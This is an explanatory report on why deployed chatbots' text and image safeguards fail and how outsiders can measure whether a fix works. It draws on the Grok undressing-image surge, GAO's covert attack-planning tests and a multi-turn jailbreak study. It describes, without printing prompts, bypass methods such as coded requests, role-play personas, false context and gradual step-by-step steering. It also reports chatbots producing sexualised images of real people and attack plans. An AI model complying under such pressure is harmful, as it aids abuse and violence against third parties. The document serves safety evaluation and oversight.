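# Safeguard failures in deployed chatbots: why text and image filters fail, and how to check that a reported fix works

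## How a chatbot's content safeguards work

A chatbot is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, to answer typed requests. The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, also accept photographs, and ChatGPT and Grok can produce and edit pictures. Their developers forbid using them to produce certain material, including instructions for crimes, encouragement of self-harm, sexual images of real people who never agreed to them, and anything that sexualises children. A content safeguard is any measure meant to stop a chatbot from producing such material. Journalists usually call it a "guardrail" or "filter".

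A request to a chatbot usually passes through several checks, some before the model answers, some inside the model and some afterwards. Software has to do nearly all of this checking, because people make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Anyone judging a company's claim to have fixed a failure needs to know roughly what the checks are, since a repair to one can leave the others unchanged.

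### A text request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to steal from a shop without getting caught.

Whether a request is prohibited depends on a written policy. OpenAI's published usage policies for ChatGPT prohibit, among other things, scams, the promotion of suicide and dangerous challenges aimed at minors. A policy defines what counts as a failure but doesn't block anything itself, and every later check is an attempt to enforce it.

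The model receives the question together with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer writes and the user does not see in the chat. These instructions can be specific. Willison (2026), in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, links to his earlier post about a new system prompt for Claude, which he says "really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics". A system prompt is easy to change, but it is only more text for the model to read, and the model may not follow it.

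The next safeguard is a classifier, a separate model that scores a request or an output as allowed or prohibited. OpenAI offers one free to outside developers. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it returns a score in each of thirteen categories, a yes-or-no flag for each category, and one overall flag. The shoplifting question belongs under "illicit", a category for which OpenAI uses shoplifting as its example.

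Somebody has to pick a *threshold*, the score above which the system blocks. If the threshold is 0.7 and the would-be thief's question scores 0.6, the system answers it. This is a *miss*, prohibited content that a safeguard lets through. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would block the thief's question, but it might also block one from a shop manager who wants to teach staff how thieves work. Refusing a harmless request like the manager's is called *over-blocking*.

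A developer can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, but it can't abolish both, because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. OpenAI summarises the overlap with a figure called AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are prohibited, and recall is the share of prohibited items that the classifier flags. An AUPRC of 1 would mean that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly. In OpenAI's tests of September 2024 the classifier reached 0.950 on sexual text and only 0.673 on instructions for self-harm. (Some of that gap may reflect how common each category was in the test data, which also moves the figure.)

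If the classifier lets the question through, the model itself may still decline. Developers train for this, by rewarding the model for turning down prohibited requests, and the result is refusal training. It has no threshold that an engineer can nudge. The habit of refusing sits in the same network that writes the answers, and a change of wording can be enough to shift it. Nor is refusal always a flat no. OpenAI now aims at what it calls safe completions, answers that help as far as the policy permits, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for an October update of two models, has one set of tests for these, another for users under 18 and further ones for deliberate attempts to get round the safeguards. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards.)

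The last check is on the chatbot's answer. In the card for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes safeguards that stop unsafe answers while the model is still writing them, and a scan that blocks unsafe output in real time. The scan covers only "certain conversations". Other software searches across conversations for patterns that would not show up in any single message.

Four or five imperfect checks in a row add up to a nearly perfect one only if they fail on different requests, and they often fail on the same ones.

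### A photo-editing request

A user might upload a photo of a colleague and ask the chatbot to show her undressed. The result would be non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or undressed images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. The text checks apply to this request too, and images need several more checks.

OpenAI has described its own set in some detail in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026. (A newer model followed in November, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for it.)

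The chatbot's safeguards check the uploaded file first. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias et al., 2026) distinguishes two techniques that companies use to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Hash matching compares an upload with digital fingerprints of images that people have already identified and verified. It can't recognise an image that nobody has catalogued, so a classifier estimates whether a new image might be abusive. OpenAI runs both on uploads, using fingerprints from its own team and the child-safety organisation Thorn, and a Thorn classifier for new material. The colleague's photograph would pass both checks because there is nothing wrong with it.

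Before a request reaches the image generator, a language model checks its text against the policy and can refuse it. OpenAI calls this an upstream refusal.

In image systems, a language model often rewrites or expands the user's request before passing it to the image generator, a step with no real counterpart in text systems. OpenAI's April 2026 card for Images 2.0 describes a reasoning process that turns a basic request into a worked-out picture. Rewriting improves the images and can also work as a safeguard. *A Safety Report*, a comparison of several companies' models, found that Google's Nano Banana Pro quietly modified risky requests to produce milder pictures, which it calls "implicit sanitization", while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 either blocked a request or let it through unchanged. On one benchmark of risky requests, the Google model gave safe results 52% of the time and the ByteDance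 model 40%.

OpenAI's next layer is what it calls a safety reasoning model, which examines all the text and images going into the generator and considers the photograph and the request together. This is important for edits because a portrait of a woman at her desk is harmless, and a request to change someone's clothes may be too, but the combination can be a violation. A check that examines only the photograph or only the request can miss it. Even a joint check can only estimate the person's age and whether they consented, because a picture doesn't establish either.

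Finally the same monitor inspects the finished image, and if it finds a violation the user sees no picture.

OpenAI tested the full system with requests written to provoke prohibited images. With the model it calls Sunburst, 77.0% of the requests ended in a harmless picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a prohibited image that a user would have seen. The last figure does not describe ordinary traffic, because these requests were deliberately hard. The results varied widely by subject. For political requests, 90.4% ended in a harmless picture and the safeguards had to block only 9.2%, while for sexual requests, 10.4% ended in a harmless picture and 89.1% were blocked. Little else would prevent prohibited sexual images if the blocking stopped working.

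Adding a layer can also block more harmless requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (March 2025), published when the company first built image generation into its main chat model, reports what happened when the chat model was also free to refuse requests, with the other safeguards already running. The share of risky requests that ended safely rose from 95.5% to 97.1%, while the share of harmless requests that got through fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. The extra layer therefore removed roughly a third of the misses and more than doubled the over-blocking. OpenAI has since replaced that system, but the trade-off remains, which is a good reason to ask how any announced fix affected harmless requests.

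### Accounts, platforms and surfaces

Some safeguards act on the user instead of the request. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* describes one that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in November 2026 to respond to attempts to sexualise children. When the system flags such an attempt, it removes the conversation, shows a warning and suspends the user's access for 24 hours. Repeat offenders risk longer suspensions, account closure and a report to the police. Other account settings depend on who the user is. For instance, OpenAI lets parents manage a teenager's access to image generation. Two people who send the same request may therefore get different results even when nothing has malfunctioned.

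If a chatbot is part of a social network, or has one built around it, the network's own moderation adds to the chatbot's safeguards. For its video app Sora 2, OpenAI ran classifiers on users' requests, frames of the finished video, transcripts of the audio, and other users' comments.

Safeguards vary with the *surface*, the way a user reaches a system, such as an app, a website, a social media account, or the programming interface (API) through which other companies build the model into their own products. Grok, for example, takes image requests in public posts on X. On the API, whoever builds the product takes on some of the safeguard duties. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points those developers to hash lists and classifiers they can install themselves, and recommends identifiers for tracing misuse to a single end user.

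A company's chatbot and its API can treat the same request differently. In *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the API kept rejecting an image request that ChatGPT always accepted, even with the API's moderation set to "low". This is one person's account, but it shows why "ChatGPT blocks this now" is a different claim from "OpenAI's model blocks this now".

### Bypassed, missed, or never blocked

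News reports use "guardrail failure" for three different kinds of event. For example, a chatbot might make a picture of a colleague in her underwear, which then turns up online.

A user may get past the safeguards with a *bypass*, or jailbreak, which is a request worded or staged so that a safeguard misses it, for example by presenting a prohibited edit as an innocent technical task. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) reports that Mindgard, a British firm that tests AI systems for weaknesses, slightly altered a harmless request that was circulating online, and ChatGPT responded with graphic violent and sexual pictures.

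A safeguard can also miss a request that the user made plainly. The clearest published figures are for a classifier that detects abuse images, whose model card OpenAI (2026) released in November. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that its main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive test images tagged as showing Black people, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. Nobody had to disguise the images for the classifier to miss them, and outsiders could not have known about the gap without OpenAI's breakdown by group.

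The remaining possibility is that the developer chose not to block underwear. In March 2025 OpenAI's head of model behaviour explained the launch rules for 4o image generation in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, and described a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards a narrower aim of preventing real-world harm. Under rules like these, some pictures that offend people are ones the developer meant to allow. Gaps in coverage can have the same effect without anyone having decided on it. OpenAI's free classifier scores images for sex, violence and self-harm, but scores only text for hate and harassment. A developer who relied on it alone would have no hate score for any picture.

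Each of these events calls for different evidence of repair. After a bypass, a slightly different trick may still work, so the evidence should cover variations. After an ordinary miss, the evidence should show how often plain requests get through. If the developer had never blocked the content, no filter failed, and the developer needs to show that it has changed the rule and that the product now applies it.

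### What an outsider can see

The person who finds the picture usually can't tell which of the three it was, because users see only what they typed and what came back, not the system prompt, the rewritten request, the scores, the thresholds, or which checks were running on that surface that day.

A refusal shows that at least one check acted, but little else. The forum user above asked the API for six images and received only a stock message saying that the safety system had rejected the request. The user could think of two explanations: the model was producing bad pictures that a filter then caught, or the API's moderation was stricter than ChatGPT's. The message gave no evidence for either. The user also noted that the API sometimes returns fewer images than requested, without explanation.

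A harmless picture is also hard to interpret. The image generator may have had no tendency to produce anything worse, or a language model may have rewritten the request before it reached the generator.

When a chatbot delivers a prohibited picture, every check that was running must have let it through or acted too late, but an outsider doesn't know which checks were running. In the Mindgard case, Malwarebytes could list the layers described in OpenAI's documentation and observe that none of them had stopped the request. Only OpenAI could find out whether the monitor had scored the finished images just below its threshold or misjudged them completely.

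In its published results for the Images 2.5 tests, OpenAI counts all blocked requests in a single column, so a reader can't tell how many the text check blocked and how many only the check on the finished image blocked. A later fix could strengthen one check and weaken the other, and the total might hardly change.

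## Recording the failure: evidence, scale and a baseline

An outside tester can record what went into the chatbot and what came out, but can't see which check failed. To tell whether a fix worked, the tester needs a *baseline*, which is the failure rate before the fix, measured by a method they can repeat afterwards.

A screenshot of one bad picture shows only that the chatbot produced it once, which is not enough for a baseline. If the chatbot refuses the same request a week later, the company may have fixed the safeguard, or the request may have worked only one time in five from the start. Once the company changes the system, outsiders can no longer test the old version to find out which.

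### What to write down

The examples here come from the flood of edited photographs that xAI's chatbot Grok posted on the social network X from late December 2025. A useful record of such a failure contains:

- The exact request, with any earlier messages in the same exchange. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) describes a user who got Grok to swap a woman's clothes for a two-piece and then asked for something skimpier. The follow-up started from a picture that Grok had already altered, so sending it with the original photo would be a different test.
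- The uploaded file itself, and whether the person in it agreed to its use. Some safeguards weigh the photo and the request together, so a new photo also makes a new test.
- The complete output, saved at once. Most of the requests that Reuters counted had disappeared from X within 90 minutes. Pictures can outlast the posts that carried them: according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, some stayed reachable at their own web addresses after the posts had gone. Both addresses belong in the record.
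- The type of account: free or paid, new or old, and the age and country on it.
- The surface, since Grok on X and Grok on its own website behaved differently.
- The date and time, with the time zone. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, date X's first restriction to 8 January, while Engadget dates it to 9 January. A record that says only "8 January" could fall on either side of the change.
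- The model version, if the product shows one. "Not shown" is a better entry than a guess.
- Every attempt, refusals included, because without the refusals there is no rate. The entry should also say what form a refusal took, since reporters who tested Grok for Reuters' *Grok still produces sexualized images* sometimes got silence, a generic error or a picture of somebody else.

The advice to save copies does not apply to sexual images that may show a child. In many countries keeping one is a crime, so the record should instead hold the web address, the time and the details of a report to a hotline or the police.

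### How the Grok incident began

In late December 2025, X added an "Edit image" button to the pictures on its network. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reports that a user could hover over any picture, type the desired change into a box, and get an altered version from Grok within seconds. The person who had posted the picture received no notice and could not opt out. The results appeared as replies, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Users could also request an edit by mentioning Grok's account under somebody's post, and Grok would answer publicly.

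Elon Musk, who controls both companies, advertised the feature on 25 December with a clip in which a user added two children to a photo of a couple. Many users put it to other uses. Just before midnight on New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a picture of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day strangers asked Grok to put her in a bikini, and it did. She told Reuters that when she protested on X, copycats asked for more explicit versions.

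AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a briefing from a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, notes that simple, direct requests were enough to produce these pictures. The incident was therefore not a bypass. Either Grok's safeguards missed plain requests or xAI had never set them to block such pictures.

Conger and colleagues, using data from the analytics company Tweet Binder, found that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days beginning that day, about fourteen times as many. The surge came after Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. X cut the volume by limiting image requests to paying users, and on 14 January it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

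The edit button has no clean "before" period, and even its starting date is unclear. Musk promoted the button on 25 December, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which produced the best-known estimate, counted from a launch on 29 December, Holyrood reports. AI Forensics describes requests to undress people as growing throughout December.

### Three million pictures

CCDH is a non-profit that campaigns against online hate. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on X. A judge dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January 2026. CCDH's campaigning and the lawsuit don't make its arithmetic wrong, and enough of the arithmetic is public to check.

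CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts. CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised and 101 (0.5%) as sexualised images that probably showed children. Each sampled image represents about 231 in the full set, which gives CCDH's estimates of 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 sexualised images of children.

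Those last digits are not meaningful, because another random sample of 20,000 images would have given slightly different counts. The usual 95% margin for a share *p* in a sample of *n* images is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the 65%, the margin is about two-thirds of a percentage point, or about 30,000 images either way on a total of 3 million. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images and is much less precise, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

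The formula accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that every image was labelled correctly, but most of the labelling was automatic. Red Hot Cyber reports that CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each image was photorealistic, whether it was sexualised and how old the person looked. People then reviewed images and confirmed the cases that appeared to involve under-18s, according to Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*.

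*Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), a news post, gives the classifier an F1 score of 95%. A news post is weak evidence, but the figure is good enough for an illustration. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, so very different classifiers can have the same score. A classifier with 91% precision and 99% recall scores about 95%, as does one with 99% precision and 91% recall. The true total would be about 2.8 million in the first case and about 3.3 million in the second. Either error is several times larger than the sampling margin. Human review would reduce it, by an amount that depends on how many images people looked at.

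Human reviewers who check the images that the model flagged as showing children can remove adults flagged by mistake, but they will miss children whom the model classified as adults unless somebody also checks the images it didn't flag.

The definition matters at least as much. According to Engadget, CCDH counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, pictures showing sexual fluids, and pictures of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. An ordinary beach scene would count. CCDH also did not examine the requests, so its total includes both edited photographs of real women and pictures of people Grok invented from a text description. The total is therefore an estimate of how many sexualised pictures Grok posted, not of how many were made without someone's consent.

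Retellings soon left out that limit. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes all 3 million as non-consensual in a summary labelled "AI generated". MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) makes the same assumption in its headline. A great many of the pictures were surely non-consensual, but CCDH didn't count those separately.

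The New York Times made its own, lower estimate. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through one AI model that detected women and another that classified images as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million over nine days, were sexual images of women. Their estimate was deliberately conservative and counted only women, so it doesn't conflict with the higher one.

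Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh looked at only 24 hours, on 5 and 6 January, and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). CCDH's total works out at about 11,400 an hour. Someone who compared a CCDH baseline with a later figure from Oh might report a 40% improvement when nothing had been fixed.

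### From half to under a tenth

AI Forensics published figures from both before and after X's first restriction, which makes its work the nearest thing to a public before-and-after comparison.

The earlier figures come from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). On 2 January Bouchaud collected 20,000 images, unfiltered by content, that Grok had posted for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, labelled whether each image showed a person and, if so, their apparent gender and age, whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini, and whether they were a recognisable public figure.

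By these labels, 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. (Bouchaud also reports that 94% of images contained a person and that 55% of those showed minimal attire, which together give about 52%.) A manual check of 100 images confirmed the shares. That sample is reasonable for checking a figure near one half, although it can only estimate the figure to within about ten percentage points either way.

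The same check is almost useless for rarer categories. Gemini labelled 2% of the images as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, so a hundred images would contain about two of these. The cut-off also includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and the 2% covers people in any clothing. Bouchaud therefore reviewed this group by hand and identified 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young. That is 0.15% of the sample, against CCDH's 0.5%. The two studies used different dates, definitions and labelling models, so the gap doesn't prove either of them wrong, but it does make direct comparisons between counts of rare images unreliable.

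In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) used a Gemini model to separate celebrities from private individuals in sexual fakes on the forum 4chan, and found that it too often mistook ordinary people for celebrities. They added a second model to check the first, and the pair was 88% accurate on 100 images that people had labelled. Bouchaud's finding that 6% of Grok's images showed public figures came from one pass of an older Gemini model, and may be too high for the same reason.

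In its January briefing, AI Forensics reported that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The briefing gives no sample size for those two days, so readers can't work out the margin of error. Bouchaud had earlier collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that at least a quarter of them asked for images, but the briefing describes all 50,000 as image requests. It also changes "18 or younger" in the earlier results to "under 18".

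A fall from half to a tenth is too large for any plausible sampling error to explain, but it is harder to interpret. AI Forensics measured a share of the pictures Grok posted, so its figures leave out requests that Grok refused and requests that users stopped sending.

The share of Grok's pictures that undress someone can fall even if its safeguard hasn't improved. Suppose that in one week users send 1,000 requests to undress someone and 500 harmless ones. Grok carries out half of the undressing requests and all of the harmless ones, so 500 of its 1,000 pictures, or 50%, undress someone. The next week, bad publicity deters people, and users send only 100 undressing requests and another 500 harmless ones. Grok still carries out half of the undressing requests, but now they account for only 50 of its 550 pictures, or 9%.

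The mix of users changed in January. According to AI Forensics, accounts with X's paid verification made 22% of the images before the restriction to subscribers and virtually all of them afterwards. Paying users may ask for different things than non-paying users do.

Separate evidence indicates that Grok's behaviour changed too. CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026) reports that by 14 January researchers and CNN's own reporters had seen Grok's X account respond differently to image requests. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that it largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. X therefore probably installed a safeguard that worked on the plainest requests. The AI Forensics share can't show how well that safeguard worked, and its sample ends on the day X announced its wider block, so it doesn't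 cover how that block performed later.

### Watching users and sending tests

Nearly all these figures come from live sampling, in which researchers collect what real users asked for or received. This method captures the requests people actually make, in greater numbers than any team of testers could produce, and nobody has to create new abusive pictures. Only live sampling could have established the scale of the Grok incident.

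But researchers can only sample what they can see. CCDH counted public posts on X, which left out private use of Grok's website and app, where the worse material seems to have been. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British body that identifies child abuse images for removal, found images on the dark web, allegedly made with Grok, that it classed as criminal. It had found nothing comparable from Grok on X, according to Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026).

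heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* explains that some of what users privately created on Grok's website came to light only because Google had indexed it. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January, and that most involved nudity or sexual activity. These conversations show that Grok still produced such material, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them because the briefing doesn't explain how they were selected, and Grok openly offered a "spicy mode" for adult content.

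Deletion also removes evidence from public view. By 15 January, only 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still up. A researcher who began collecting that day would have found far fewer of these images, even if Grok had produced the same ones.

The search method can also determine the result. *Grok’d*, by the investigative non-profit Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), analyses about 1,600 image requests from one hour on 7 January. Of those aimed at women, 98% were sexualised. CIR states that it found the requests by searching for keywords, so the 98% partly reflects the words it chose.

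Reuters came closer to a true failure rate with a small manual count. Its reporters watched public requests for ten minutes on 2 January and counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more, a failure rate of at least 27% if partial compliance is included. The outcomes of the other 74 are unclear, because Grok may have refused them or answered in posts that disappeared before anyone looked.

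Sending test requests solves several of these problems. The tester knows how many requests went out, sees every refusal and can reach private surfaces. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that rates technology for families, tested Grok through its app, website and X account. It used accounts that represented users aged 13 to 17 and tried several settings, including Kids Mode. Someone could repeat those tests with the same accounts and settings after a fix.

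A test can also take very little effort. A CIR staff member uploaded a childhood photo of themselves to Grok's website, without logging in or proving their age, and got it back with a bikini added. One such result shows that the website's safeguards can fail, but not how often they do.

A test's failure rate depends on which requests the tester chooses. A set full of extreme requests may produce a low failure rate even though the filter misses the mild requests that thousands of people send every hour. Tests also can't show how many people a failure has harmed.

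It is sensible to collect a live sample before testing, because it shows what users ask for. A tester can then draw a fixed set of requests from the sample, pair them with photographs of consenting adults, and send each one several times from free and paid accounts on every surface, keeping a full record. With Grok, there were only about two weeks to do this between Musk's Christmas Day post and the first restriction, and for much of that time nobody knew how big the problem was.

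If nobody outside the company records a baseline in time, the company's logs may still contain the data for one, including private chats, refusals and deleted posts that outsiders never saw. On 8 January the European Commission extended an order requiring X to preserve its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026.

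## Why safeguards on text fail

Plain requests were enough to produce the Grok pictures, but chatbots usually refuse a plain request for help with something as serious as a bombing. Their text safeguards tend to fail later, when a user who has been refused tries another approach. The US government tested this in 2026.

### Refused, then answered

In spring 2026, staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and investigations for Congress, tried to get attack plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO published the results in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators picked the four chatbots using survey and web-traffic data. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb meant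 to kill many people and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid.

All four chatbots resisted in some way, such as by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. But in under 12 hours, each also supplied information that GAO judged usable in an attack. GAO withheld its prompts and didn't say which chatbot produced which plan.

The term "usable" needs qualifying because the investigators assembled the plans themselves, using the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, and did not test every instruction. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps and a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror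 attack* (2026) reports that GAO acknowledged the details weren't new, but argued that the chatbots had reduced weeks or months of planning to hours.

Anthropic objected that GAO never compared its investigators with people working without a chatbot, so GAO couldn't tell how much the chatbots had helped. That's a fair objection to the claim about speed, and GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful. The objection matters less for judging the safeguards, which were meant to stop this material whether or not a search engine could also find it.

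GAO ran four tests, one per chatbot. It agreed with Anthropic that this was too few for statistical significance and that the results don't support a ranking. The tests don't establish a failure rate either, although the companies' own counts give some indication of one. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that, by one company's count of more than 300 GAO prompts, about a third got harmless answers, a third were refused, and a third were redirected towards something less harmful. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and identified three that fell short of its policies.

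Three in 325 is less than 1%, a figure a company could truthfully advertise. But Kevin Walsh, who spoke for GAO about the tests, said "we got the nefarious information that we were after". Someone planning an attack needs only a few answers and can ignore the refusals. The failure rate per request can therefore be low even when the rate per determined user is high, and a company that announces the first should not let readers assume the second is also low.

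### How a refusal gives way

Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the kinds of technique GAO catalogued: putting requests into code, role-playing, passing off a harmful request as legitimate, and moving towards the goal in small, innocent-looking steps. None was new. They work for different reasons, so a fix for one may do nothing against the others.

Coded requests can get past refusal training because a model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. Models learn to read ciphers, minor languages and odd file formats from an enormous body of training text. Refusal training comes later and uses far fewer examples, most of them in ordinary wording. The developer can add coded examples, but each new model can read more forms than the last, so there are always more to cover.

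Developers reward a model both for doing what users ask and for refusing some requests. These goals rarely conflict because most requests are harmless. A role-playing bypass deliberately makes the two goals conflict. For example, a user may ask the model to stay in character as someone who would never refuse, so that refusing also means failing at the task. Walsh called the chatbots assistive products whose assistance "will help good guys, and it'll help bad guys". A developer can train the model to refuse more readily, but it will then also refuse more harmless requests, including some from novelists.

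A false explanation can work because a chatbot knows little about its user beyond what the user types. The would-be shoplifter from the first section can claim to be the shop manager. OpenAI's published rules for its models require them to refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be fine in another context. This rule is sensible because a nurse and a poisoner might ask the same question about a dose. But better reading comprehension mainly helps a chatbot catch careless users who reveal their intent. It doesn't help much against a competent liar, because the user supplies the context.

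Information about the account is harder to fake than a sentence in the chat, but a chatbot may barely use it. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) describes tests by CNN and CCDH, the campaign group that counted the Grok images. The two organizations set up accounts for two 13-year-olds, one in the US and one in Ireland, and collected more than 700 responses about planning violence from ten chatbots. Eight of the ten assisted, and Perplexity and Meta AI did so in nearly every exchange.

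The small-steps technique spreads a harmful request over several messages. A user seeking prohibited instructions can start with the history of the subject, move to general principles, and then ask about one detail at a time. Each question may be one that a chemistry student would ask, and only the combined answers are harmful. In a December 2025 briefing, GAO explained that this gradual steering exploits a model's tendency to comply. The earlier answers also become part of the text that the model is continuing. By the tenth message, that text shows an assistant helpfully discussing the subject, and a sudden refusal doesn't fit the pattern well.

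A safeguard that scores one message at a time can't detect this, because nothing is wrong with any one message. A safeguard that reads the whole conversation has a better chance, though the user can split the work between separate chats or different companies' chatbots. Such a safeguard may also act too late. According to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, both chatbots in the grid scenario removed some information after giving it to the investigators. GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. A third company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended.

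A classifier learns from examples labelled by people or other models, and its scores are reliable only for text that resembles those examples. Slang, deliberate misspellings, a language with few training examples or a new code word can lower a harmful request's score below the threshold. Developers also have a reason to keep classifiers small, because they run on every request. A small classifier may fail to interpret an instruction that the larger chatbot understands.

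### One message or a whole conversation

GAO's tests show that persistence can work, but not how often. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tried to measure its success rate by testing 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They work for Cisco, a network equipment maker that also sells AI security products.

The researchers sent each model the same 2,006 single messages, written to provoke a prohibited answer. They also used 6,986 attacks across 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could react to the model's replies by rewording a refused request, adopting a persona or splitting a task into smaller parts. For both tests they reported an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieved their aim.

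| Model | Single messages | Attacks in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

GPT-5.4 looks almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 in the first column but about half as safe in the second. A developer that tested only single messages could accurately report a 3% failure rate even though one in four attacks succeeded in conversation.

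The two Grok rows are the same model with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the model works through a problem in writing before it answers, which halved the success rate in conversation. Customers can't necessarily see which setting a product uses. If a company tests a fix with reasoning on but serves some users with it off, the test doesn't cover what those users get.

All three Amazon models did much better in conversation than on single messages, by 26 to 35 percentage points, despite the claim in the report's subtitle that frontier models "collapse under iterative pressure". Conley and Chang rightly treat this as evidence that both kinds of test are needed. But the two tests sorted their requests by different categories and do not appear to have used matched requests, so some of the gap may come from one set being harder than the other for a particular model. A cleaner experiment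 would try to get the same prohibited results through single messages and through conversation.

Sampling error is a smaller problem. Each model faced about 466 conversational attacks, so GPT-5.4's 25% has a margin of error of about plus or minus four points if every attack is independent. But the conversations contained nearly five attacks each. If attacks within a conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample is closer to 97 conversations and the margin is closer to nine points. The rise from 3% to 25% is too large for sampling error to explain under either calculation, but the order of the eight models that scored between 8% and 16% in conversation does not mean much.

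Some other limits affect how far anyone can apply these numbers:

- Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that surround a finished product. Their rates describe the model's own refusals, and ChatGPT or Gemini as people use them might do better.
- The team deliberately included messages with a record of success. The rates don't estimate how often ordinary users get prohibited answers.
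- The prohibited material ranges widely. Among single messages, hate speech (28%), profanity (26%) and specialised advice (23%) had the highest success rates. A chatbot that swears on request has failed the test, but few people would put that next to a bomb plan.
- The conversational results for individual subjects rest on very few attacks. The rate was 61% for murder and 4% for bomb threats, but each model usually faced only five attacks on a subject.
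- Every request was an attack, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The results don't show whether the models with low rates also turned away harmless users.

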